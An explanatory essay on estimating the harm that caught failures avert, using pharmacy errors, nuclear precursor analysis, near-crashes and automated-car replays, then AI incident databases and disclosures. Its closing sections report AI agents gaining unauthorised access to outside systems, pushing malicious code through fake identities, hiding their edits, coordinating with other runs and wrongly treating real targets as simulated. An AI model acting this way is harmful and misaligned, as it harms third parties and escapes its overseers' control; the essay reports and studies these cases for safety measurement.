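The controller who noticed the second Black Hawk near Reagan National in May 2025 may have prevented a collision, or the two aircraft might have missed each other anyway. A fixed ratio can't distinguish these cases because it gives every catch the same value. The alternative is to estimate, separately for each event, the chance of harm without the catch but with the other safeguards still in place, which is *p* in the formula for harm averted.

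Suppose a hospital pharmacy catches 100 wrong doses in a month. Ninety were only slightly wrong, and each had a 0.1% chance of harming the patient. Nine had a 5% chance, and one, a tenfold overdose, had a 50% chance. These figures already allow for the nurses' usual checks. If each catch removed the risk completely, the pharmacy averted this much harm:

| Catches | Chance of harm without the catch | Patients saved from harm, on average |
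|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | | 1.04 |

Nearly half of the total comes from one catch. A ratio of 300 to 1 would give 0.33 (100 ÷ 300), and a manager who counts every catch as a prevented accident would claim 100. The ratio would still give 0.33 in a month with no overdose or in a month with two, when the correct estimates might be 0.54 and 1.54.

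If the pharmacists stopped recording the 90 minor errors but still corrected them, the number of recorded catches would fall by 90%, but the estimate of harm averted would fall by only 9%. The estimate depends much more on whether they judged the overdose correctly. If its chance of harm were 20% instead of 50%, the estimate would fall to 0.74.

The total is an average, so the pharmacy may have saved nobody that month. There is a 29% chance that none of the 100 doses would have harmed anyone.

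### Putting an event into a reactor's risk model

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to estimate the risk that individual events would lead to core damage, which happens when a reactor's fuel overheats badly. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and NRC inspectors work permanently at each site. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) calls compliance "virtually absolute", so these reports depend much less on people's willingness to submit them than NASA's aviation reports do. The reports still have gaps, because the rules usually don't require plants to report the failure of one of several duplicate units.

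The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. A contractor compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, and removes about 85% of them.
2. An NRC analyst reviews the rest. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to rule an event out.
3. For the remaining events, the analyst changes the plant's risk model to match what happened and calculates the chance of core damage.
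4. A second analyst checks the result. If the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment.

The risk model is a set of branching diagrams. Each starts with a problem, such as a loss of outside power, and splits at every safeguard into one branch where the safeguard works and another where it fails. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the chance of following it. If the backup generators fail one time in 100, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 50, and the crew fails to restore power in time in half of those cases, a loss of outside power has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage along that path. The model adds up the chances for all paths that end in core damage.

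The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 or more and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or more. The latest significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, where inspectors found cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, among other problems. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

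An event that disrupts a reactor's operation must also be riskier than certain common faults at the same plant to qualify as a precursor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), a transformer fire at the Waterford plant had a 6 in a million chance of leading to core damage but did not qualify, because Waterford's own threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of power at South Texas did qualify, at 4 in a million. A count of precursors would therefore include only the less dangerous of these two events.

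### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a windstorm with gusts up to about 130 mph hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power lines. The reactor shut down automatically. Two emergency diesel generators had already started because of a disturbance on the grid, and they powered the safety systems for about 25 hours. During that time, debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling-water supply, and operators had to bypass it.

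The fuel suffered no damage. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the chance of core damage, given the storm, at 8 in 10,000. To get this figure, the analyst set the chances of losing outside power, of the strainer clogging, and of a fire pump being out of service to 1, because all three had happened. The analyst also assumed that outside power would not return within 12 hours. The generators had worked, but the analyst kept their usual chances of failure, which prevents a lucky outcome from making the event look safe.

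The most likely path to core damage made up about 35% of the total. On this path, both generators and two separate pumping systems fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

The figure of 8 in 10,000 is the risk that remained with the plant's safeguards at their usual reliability, not the harm averted. To value one safeguard, the analyst has to run the model again without it. The NRC did this for the portable pumps and generators that American plants must keep for extreme emergencies. Without them, the chance of core damage would have been about 78 in 10,000. The portable equipment therefore lowered the chance by about 70 in 10,000, but a count of catches would have left it out because the staff never moved it into position.

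These numbers apply only to Duane Arnold, which had two emergency generators and no second reactor to borrow power from. NRC staff examined eight other plants with different designs, and *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) concludes that the risk from a similar storm would vary significantly between them. For example, a plant with an extra generator that does not depend on the same cooling water as the others would be at less risk.

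The estimate also depends heavily on judgements about people and equipment. The NRC's 90% range is 1 to 20 in 10,000. The estimate would rise by 135% if staff were five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment, and by 89% if bypassing the strainer doubled the chance that the generator would stop running. The NRC had no established failure rates for the portable equipment and assumed it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment.

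In most precursors, nothing disrupts the reactor, but a piece of safety equipment turns out to have been broken for some time. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were of this kind. For these, the NRC calculates the extra risk over the period when the equipment was broken, not the harm averted by finding it. Suppose a broken generator adds a risk of 1 in a million each month. If a test finds the fault after three months, the precursor scores 3 in a million. If the next test would have found it a month later, finding it now averted a risk of only 1 in a million.

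### Adding up the chances

It is tempting to add up the chances for all precursors to find out how many core damage accidents to expect. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, write this estimate as:

Expected core damage accidents ≈ Σ (chance of core damage given each observed precursor)

Dividing the summed risk by the number of years that reactors have operated gives a yearly rate. The NRC publishes a similar sum as an index. Like the pharmacy's total, it depends mostly on a few events. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the summed risk.

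In *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, Travers (1998) gave the NRC's commissioners several reasons not to treat the sum as the true rate. The models leave out some kinds of accident, the statistics on particular events are sparse, and the sum omits events that could have happened but did not. It can also count the same risk twice.

A simplified example shows how this double counting works. A plant loses outside power once every ten years on average, and its only backup generator is broken 1% of the time. If the power fails while the generator is broken, the core melts. On average, 1,000 years of operation would include 100 power losses, one of which would happen while the generator is broken and cause an accident.

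An analyst who adds up the precursors gets about two expected accidents. The 99 power losses that the generator covered each carry a 1% chance of core damage, which adds up to about one accident. The generator was also broken for ten years in total, and one power loss would be expected in that time, which adds another. This counts the same combination twice, once as a power loss during which the generator might have failed and once as a generator failure during which the power might have been lost. Including the accident itself as a 1 would bring the sum to three. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the NRC gave the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island a value of 1, even though the valve that stuck open might have closed.

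Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show that the sum overestimates the rate of core damage. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the sum with three other estimates of the rate, but notes that the true rate is unknown, so nobody can measure the error of any of these estimates.

Incomplete models, by contrast, lead to underestimates of risk. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that the models also underestimate risk because they can't account for links between the events that threaten a reactor and the safeguards that protect it. At Duane Arnold, the link was a storm that cut off outside power and also clogged the cooling supply of a generator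 that was replacing it. The NRC could include this link after the storm, but before it, a model that treated the two failures as unrelated would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

Changes in method can also look like changes in safety. The NRC identified 63 precursors for 1987 and 32 for 1988, but the 1988 total included only events above 1 in a million, and only 33 of the 1987 events reached that level. The apparent halving came almost entirely from the new threshold. Sattison therefore warns against using the programme's reports to judge overall trends in risk.

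Real accidents provide only a rough check. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which some guidelines require of new plants, the expected number would be 0.15. The chance of three or more accidents, counting Fukushima as one, would be about 1 in 2,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit for older plants, the expected number would be 1.5, which is compatible with three. The accident record can therefore rule out the lower rate as a worldwide historical average, but it can't show whether the NRC was right about Duane Arnold.

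### Near-crashes on the road

Road researchers can't build a detailed risk model for every car and driver, so they usually start with what they can observe. In the 100-Car Study, researchers at Virginia Tech recorded drivers for about a year with cameras and sensors in their cars. *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reported 15 near-crashes for every crash. The study's final report, published a year later, listed 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data, or about 11 near-crashes for every crash.

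Both ratios depend on what counts as a crash. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the study counted any physical contact with a vehicle, object or pedestrian, including hitting a kerb at more than 35 mph. Many of these events would never appear in police records, so the ratio of near-crashes to police-reported crashes would be much higher.

Virginia Tech describes every near-crash as a successful evasive manoeuvre by a driver. All 761 near-crashes therefore count as caught failures, but some might not have become crashes without the manoeuvre. When a driver brakes hard for a car that has pulled out, the other driver might have stopped in time even if the first driver hadn't braked, or the first car might have passed with a metre to spare.

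Researchers have mostly argued about a different use of near-crashes, as substitutes for crashes when studying what makes driving dangerous. Near-crashes are attractive for this because the 69 crashes in the 100-Car data soon become too few when divided by cause. NHTSA tested this use on the same data by checking how precise the resulting risk estimates were and whether they were biased.

Adding near-crashes to crash data makes an estimate more precise, but it also biases the estimate if the behaviour being studied affects crashes and near-crashes differently. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove that bias. Suppose that using a phone triples crashes but only doubles near-crashes, because a driver looking at a screen often doesn't brake at all. If other drivers have 11 near-crashes for every crash, a researcher who combined the two would conclude that phones roughly double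 the risk (25 events compared with 12).

Near-crashes are therefore good stand-ins for crashes only when the behaviour multiplies the number of both by the same factor. This is the same stable-ratio requirement, applied to one behaviour at a time. Researchers can test it for common causes, where they have enough crashes to compare, but they have to assume it for rare causes, where they most need the extra data.

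### Extrapolating from how close vehicles came

A near-crash with a gap of 10 centimetres is more worrying than one with a gap of 2 metres, but counting near-crashes gives both the same weight. Some researchers therefore use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events, such as floods, more extreme than any on record. *NsBM-GAT* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with the first model to use this theory to link dangerous road events to crashes.

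A common measure of closeness is time-to-collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time-to-collision of two seconds. A value of zero is a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual method, which runs as follows:

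1. Record the shortest time-to-collision in each encounter.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that fall below it, known as conflicts.
3. Fit a curve to show how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get closer.
4. Extend the curve to zero and read off the chance of a crash.

The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which gives:

Chance that a conflict is a crash = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

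Here *u* is the threshold, *σ* describes how widely the conflicts are spread below it, and *ξ* sets the shape of the curve. A negative *ξ* makes very close encounters rarer. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

This method needs no crash records, but its answer depends on the part of the curve with the fewest data. The table compares four curves with a threshold of 1.5 seconds. In all four, the conflicts have an average time-to-collision of 1.2 seconds.

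| Shape (ξ) | Spread (σ), in seconds | Expected crashes per 1,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 12 |

With 100 conflicts, chance can shift the estimated shape by about 0.2 in either direction, so a researcher could not reliably tell these curves apart, even though the highest prediction is about 100 times the lowest. With several thousand conflicts the shape becomes much more certain, but the researcher still has to assume that the same curve continues all the way to a crash.

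Extreme value methods extrapolate only from conflicts that did occur, so they leave out some dangerous situations. If one car follows a few metres behind another, both at 70 mph, the gap is not closing and there is no time-to-collision, although the second driver could not stop in time if the first braked suddenly. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a separate measure for such cases.

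Extreme value methods estimate how many crashes to expect from drivers who react as usual, because the recorded distances show how close vehicles came after the drivers had braked or swerved. The methods therefore can't show how many crashes those reactions prevented. They are more useful for judging a change to the road. If a city redesigns a junction and the predicted number of crashes drops from four a year to one, the redesign may be averting about three a year.

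The city can check that prediction against its crash records, which makes it easier to test than an estimate of core damage. The test still takes time, because a junction that averages one crash a year has an 8% chance of three or more in the first year. Police records also miss many minor collisions, which drivers may not report because they are embarrassed or fear higher insurance premiums, so the prediction and the records must cover crashes of the same severity.

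### Replaying what an automated car would have done

Engineers can estimate more directly what a catch averted when it happens in a test of an automated car. A trained driver sits behind the wheel and can take over if something seems wrong. The car records the position and speed of everything around it, so engineers can reconstruct the scene in a simulator, let the software continue driving from the moment of the takeover, and see whether the simulated car hits anything.

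*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) gives results from this method for the robotaxi company Waymo. The data covered more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 and with a trained driver on board. InfoQ (2020) reports 18 real collisions and 29 simulated ones, in which the car would probably have hit something if the driver had not taken over.

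This simulation is a much better basis for claiming that collisions were prevented than the number of takeovers. A driver may take over because the car is hesitating at a junction, or as a precaution, and the simulation can exclude such cases. In principle, it also keeps the other safeguards in place, because the simulated car can still brake for itself and other drivers can still avoid it.

The recording only shows how other people reacted to the human driver, so if a cyclist swerved when the car braked, the engineers must decide what the cyclist would have done if the car had kept going. According to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*, Waymo conceded that replays can't predict exactly what would have happened, but argued that they can be more realistic than purely invented scenes because everything up to the takeover is real.

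Counting only probable collisions also discards information. If the pharmacy did the same with its 100 wrong doses, the nine with a 5% chance of harm would count as zero, although together they account for 0.45 of the 1.04 patients. The overdose would count as one if its chance of harm was above 50%, and as zero if it was below. A better method would be to simulate each takeover many times, varying how quickly the other road users react. If the simulated car hits the cyclist in 50 of 1,000 runs, the takeover averted about a twentieth of a collision.

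Scanlon (2021) raises a related concern about studies that take a crash from a police report and simulate what automated software would have done in the same situation. A single simulated run may not represent how the software would usually perform, so the results need further analysis.

Engineers can test the simulator on drives in which nobody took over. They stop the recording a few seconds early, let the simulator continue, and compare the result with what happened. If simulated pedestrians step back from the kerb more often than real ones did, the simulator will underestimate collisions. But these drives are mostly ordinary, so the simulator could pass the test and still be wrong about the last second before a crash.

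Driving without anyone at the wheel provides another check. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined Waymo's first million such miles in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*. Nobody reported an injury, and only two collisions were comparable to those in a national database of crashes serious enough that a vehicle needed towing.

These results are encouraging about Waymo's safety, but they are weak evidence of the replays' accuracy. The 18 real and 29 simulated collisions in 2019 and 2020 amount to about 7.7 per million miles, a rate that includes even the slightest contacts. A fair test would compare collisions of the same severity, on similar roads and with the same version of the software. Even then, two collisions in a million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles.

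Driverless cars also produce no driver takeovers to replay. Recent research has made more use of how close automated cars come to other vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of traffic safety measures, describes a 2025 study by Anis and colleagues that used automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In 2026 they extended it to whole road corridors and to near misses with roadside structures. The sensors improved the measurements, but both studies used extreme value methods, so the results still depended on extending a curve to zero.

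### Two checks that stop the same failures

The pharmacy's figures allowed for the nurses' checks. If the pharmacists and nurses each claimed credit without allowing for the other's check, they would count some prevented harm twice.

Suppose 1,000 failures meet two checks in turn, and each check stops 90% of the failures that reach it. Any failure that gets past both harms one person. The first check catches 900, the second catches 90 of the remaining 100, and 10 people are harmed. The table shows what would happen with fewer checks.

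| Checks in place | People harmed |
|---|---|
| Both | 10 |
| Only the first | 100 |
| Only the second | 100 |
| Neither | 1,000 |

The team that runs the first check may claim to have prevented 900 harms. The other team may reply that its check alone would have stopped 900 of the failures. Both statements are true, but adding the two figures gives 1,800 prevented harms from 1,000 failures.

Removing either check would raise the number of people harmed from 10 to 100, so each check averts 90 harms when the other is in place. The first check makes ten times as many catches as the second, but each averts only a tenth of a harm on average, because the second check would have stopped nine in ten of the same failures. Each catch by the second check averts one harm, because there is no later check to stop the failure.

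The two checks together avert 990 harms. Each averts 90 that the other would miss, and either could have averted the remaining 810 alone. An organisation can divide the credit for those 810 however it likes, but it should not use the result to decide which checks to keep. That decision should depend on how many more harms would occur, which is 90 if it drops one check and 990 if it drops both.

This calculation assumes that the second check is equally good at stopping every kind of failure. In practice, both checks may tend to catch the same failures. If 900 of the failures are obvious and 100 are impossible to see, each check alone will stop 90%, but the second will catch nothing that the first has missed. The first check's 900 catches would then have averted no harm, since the second would have caught them all.

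An organisation can find out how much two checks overlap by running a seeded test on the second check alone. It plants failures like those the first check usually catches, then counts how many the second check catches. The people running the second check should believe that the first is working as usual, because they may be more careful if they know that nobody has checked before them.

### Comparing estimates with the failures that got through

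Failures that the first check missed can also show whether the estimates of harm are right. Some wrong doses get past the pharmacists every month, and a review of patients' records can find many of them. If the pharmacists' figure of 5% is right, about one in 20 of the missed errors in that group should have harmed a patient. The review must include errors that a nurse stopped, because the pharmacists allowed for nurses' checks in their figure. The people who grade the errors should not know which ones harmed a patient, since an error that injured someone is likely to look more dangerous to them.

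If reviewers find 400 missed errors in the 5% group and 20 of them harmed a patient, the true chance of harm is probably between 3% and 8%. This comparison bases the estimate on evidence instead of a guess, but it could still mislead if the missed errors were subtler than the ones pharmacists caught.

The pharmacy will have much more trouble checking its figure for overdoses, because pharmacists will miss very few of them. If reviewers find ten missed overdoses, five of which harmed the patient, the true chance of harm could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The one overdose in the original 100 catches could therefore add anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 of a harmed patient to the estimate. If 20 hospitals graded their errors in the same way and pooled 200 such cases, half of them harmful, the range would narrow to between 43% and 57%.

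## What counts of caught AI failures show

Most published figures on AI failures are counts, with no estimate of how much harm each failure could have done. AI developers and government testers count the failures they catch, while public databases count those reported in the news. A count may rise because safeguards are stopping more failures, because AI systems are failing more often, or because people are looking harder and publishing more of what they find.

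The counts also cover different events. The table separates four kinds that people often call "AI incidents". An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own.

| What people count | Example |
|---|---|
| Harms reported in the press | A scammer uses a faked video call to steal money from a company |
| Hazards without harm | A researcher shows that a chatbot would give a child dangerous advice |
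| Failures caught in testing | A tester finds that an AI agent has tried to break into an outsider's computer |
| Failures caught in use | A company's monitoring stops an agent before it deletes a customer's files |

Only the last two rows contain caught failures. Catching a failure in testing prevents harm only if the failure would otherwise have happened in use and the developer then fixes the model or holds it back.

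### Two databases of news reports

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor separates harms from hazards. According to the definitions quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, which relies on community contributors, counts alleged harms and near harms together. Both databases include deliberate misuse such as fraud, so many of their incidents are not accidents in the usual sense.

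Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, in spring 2026, the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. The database's numbering had reached 1633 by the time its editors entered an event from July 2026.

The OECD's figures form an upside-down pyramid, with about 0.6 hazards for every incident. Heinrich's pyramid had ten accidents without injury for every injury. Most harmless AI failures are probably missing from the OECD's figures, because journalists write about people who lost money or died and seldom about failures that hurt nobody. That is more plausible than AI failures usually causing harm. These totals therefore can't supply a near-miss ratio for AI.

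Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months and reached 435 in January 2026. It therefore recorded nearly as many incidents in an average month as the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025, although both draw mainly on the news. The OECD uses software to collect articles in many languages, whereas the AI Incident Database relies on human editors to check each submission, who work more slowly and whose coverage leans towards English-language media.

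The yearly totals also keep changing because the editors still add incidents from earlier years. By early 2026 they had had a year longer to find incidents from 2024 than from 2025, so the 55% rise may turn out to be an underestimate.

### How press coverage moves the totals

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and an entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If half of all harms passed each step, about 1.6% would reach the database (0.5^6). If 60% passed each step, 4.7% would, so the count would triple without any change in the amount of harm.

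Harms differ greatly in how easily they pass these steps. A shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager can spread online within hours, while a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes may run for years in a country where no journalist looks into it. The AI Incident Database also relies on a small group of enthusiasts. 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions, so the count could fall if some of them lost interest.

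Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event, but only within a four-day window, so an article about a death in March and another about the resulting lawsuit in September can become two incidents. The monitor also picks up articles about a type of harm in general rather than a specific event.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much this matters in a case study of chatbots and suicide in the United States. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when someone sought support about it. The table compares several ways of measuring the change.

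| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 10 |
| Separate cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share of those conversations with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.6 |

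The last row suggests that the average conversation became safer, but the number of conversations grew so quickly that the total number of bad replies still rose. Someone who read only the first two rows would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The estimates in the lower half of the table are rough. Mengesha and colleagues started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to American users of all chatbots, which they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. For the share of bad replies, they used OpenAI's tests of its own models, which gave about 60% until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% from October. OpenAI ran these tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Other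 companies' chatbots may also have improved less than OpenAI's.

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much such errors could change the result. In 59% of their simulation runs, use rose while the rate of bad replies fell. Both rose in 10% of runs, and in the rest the changes were too small to classify. The estimate is uncertain, but unlike a count of news stories, it helps answer the right question.

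### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists have long worked with case counts that are late, incomplete and sensitive to publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database. Its model makes three corrections and then sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion".

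The first correction is for delay. Incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to enter the record, so recent months always look safer than they were. Epidemiologists deal with this by "nowcasting", which in its simplest form is a division:

Corrected count = incidents recorded so far / share normally recorded by this point

If 30 of last month's incidents have appeared in the database, and it normally has 60% of a month's incidents by now, the corrected count is 50. This correction works only while the delays stay the same. If editors clear a backlog, more incidents than usual will have appeared by now, and the corrected count will be too high.

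The second correction divides incidents by exposure. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles that companies reported driving in California. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings), so they instead used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

To correct for publicity, they estimated how the number of deepfake incidents rises and falls with Google searches for "deepfake", and removed that part of the variation. The raw count of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the corrected series had already risen in March 2022. However, people may search for deepfakes because deepfake fraud has become more common, in which case the correction also removes some of the real increase.

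Self-driving cars allowed a test of the model, because companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the AI Incident Database recorded zero to four incidents a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. The model assigned the same phase from both sources in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

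Some of this mismatch probably arises because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, which the state's collision reports were not designed to cover. But Abraham and colleagues also conclude that no model of this kind is adequate by itself. They recommend that experts who know where and how companies use the technology judge the corrected data, much as health officials do in an epidemic.

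Their attempt to measure the trend in risk was also inconclusive. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall between December 2020 and November 2024, but a decline of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.27).

### What developers disclose

The public learns of failures inside AI companies mainly when somebody discloses them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

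This doesn't show that the agents behaved better after June. If OpenAI takes about four months to investigate a case and publish it, a list compiled in October will contain many cases from May and June and few from September, however the agents behaved in September. OpenAI also decides which cases are serious enough to publish, so a lower threshold would lengthen the list even if the agents had not changed.

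In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026). For about three months, any government count of such breaches would have been too low. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the agent did get into the portal, so counting the breach as a caught failure would credit a safeguard that had not worked in time.

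Disclosures also come in clusters. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its *Incident Report* (2026) on agents that had targeted real people. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* adds that OpenAI disclosed the same day that a testing company, Irregular, had accidentally given some OpenAI models internet access, which let them hack a real target. One disclosure probably led other organisations to check their records or publish what they had found, so a chart by publication date would make the attacks look like a sudden wave in one week.

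Anthropic's searches most clearly show how the count depends on search effort. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the first three incidents came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test. That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

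Dividing incidents by transcripts gives one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the last. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from work in which a model had little opportunity to attack anyone. The models had not become any safer between the two searches. A useful rate would count only the tests in which a model was attempting an attack and could reach the internet.

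The last search is reassuring about one kind of failure, if the scan works well. The scan found all four known incidents, but one that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four beforehand and may have designed the scan with them in mind. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed any serious failure that did not involve the internet.

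Monitoring at other developers has changed too. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI watched its internal agents in July, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. If OpenAI publishes more cases in 2027, better monitoring could explain the increase even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

### What the law adds to the count

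New reporting duties will also raise official counts, but these duties cover few near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

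California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report deaths and injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model, and harm from catastrophic risks. It also covers one kind of event that need not have harmed anyone yet, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke such behaviour does not count. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of a reportable event for a law that takes effect in 2027.

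AISI's incident would probably not qualify under either law, because it caused no known harm and the agents tried to deceive outsiders rather than their developers. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses involving AI.

A legal deadline can also change the period in which an event is counted. If Australia had required companies to report such breaches within 15 days, the Medicare breach would have entered the government's records in June or July instead of September. A new reporting duty may leave the public count unchanged because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish the individual reports.

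Some proposals would instead encourage voluntary reports. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, if they disclose near misses. These incentives resemble the protection American pilots get for reporting to NASA, and would probably increase the number of reports in the same way.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems mainly as a way to learn what harm AI causes after release and which existing regulators could act on it. An incomplete list of reports can still be valuable for that purpose.

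### What AISI's testers caught

For AI agents, the nearest thing to an estimate of the harm that catches averted comes from AISI's investigation of its July incident.

AISI gave seven models a security exercise in which an agent must find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

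In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the first such behaviour, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

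The number of catches depends on the unit. AISI counted 19 actions in ten runs, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* records all of them as one incident. Outsiders made the most important catch. AISI's monitoring was not designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and its alarm could prevent only what the agents might have done after 28 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that unauthorised actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The true rate under the same conditions would probably be between 11% and 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had.

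### Replaying the incident

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation so that they could run it repeatedly without endangering anyone and measure how often a model attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

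Replays let researchers change one thing at a time, so they can test explanations that a count of the original 19 actions could not. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This is evidence against the idea that a clearer warning would have prevented the incident.

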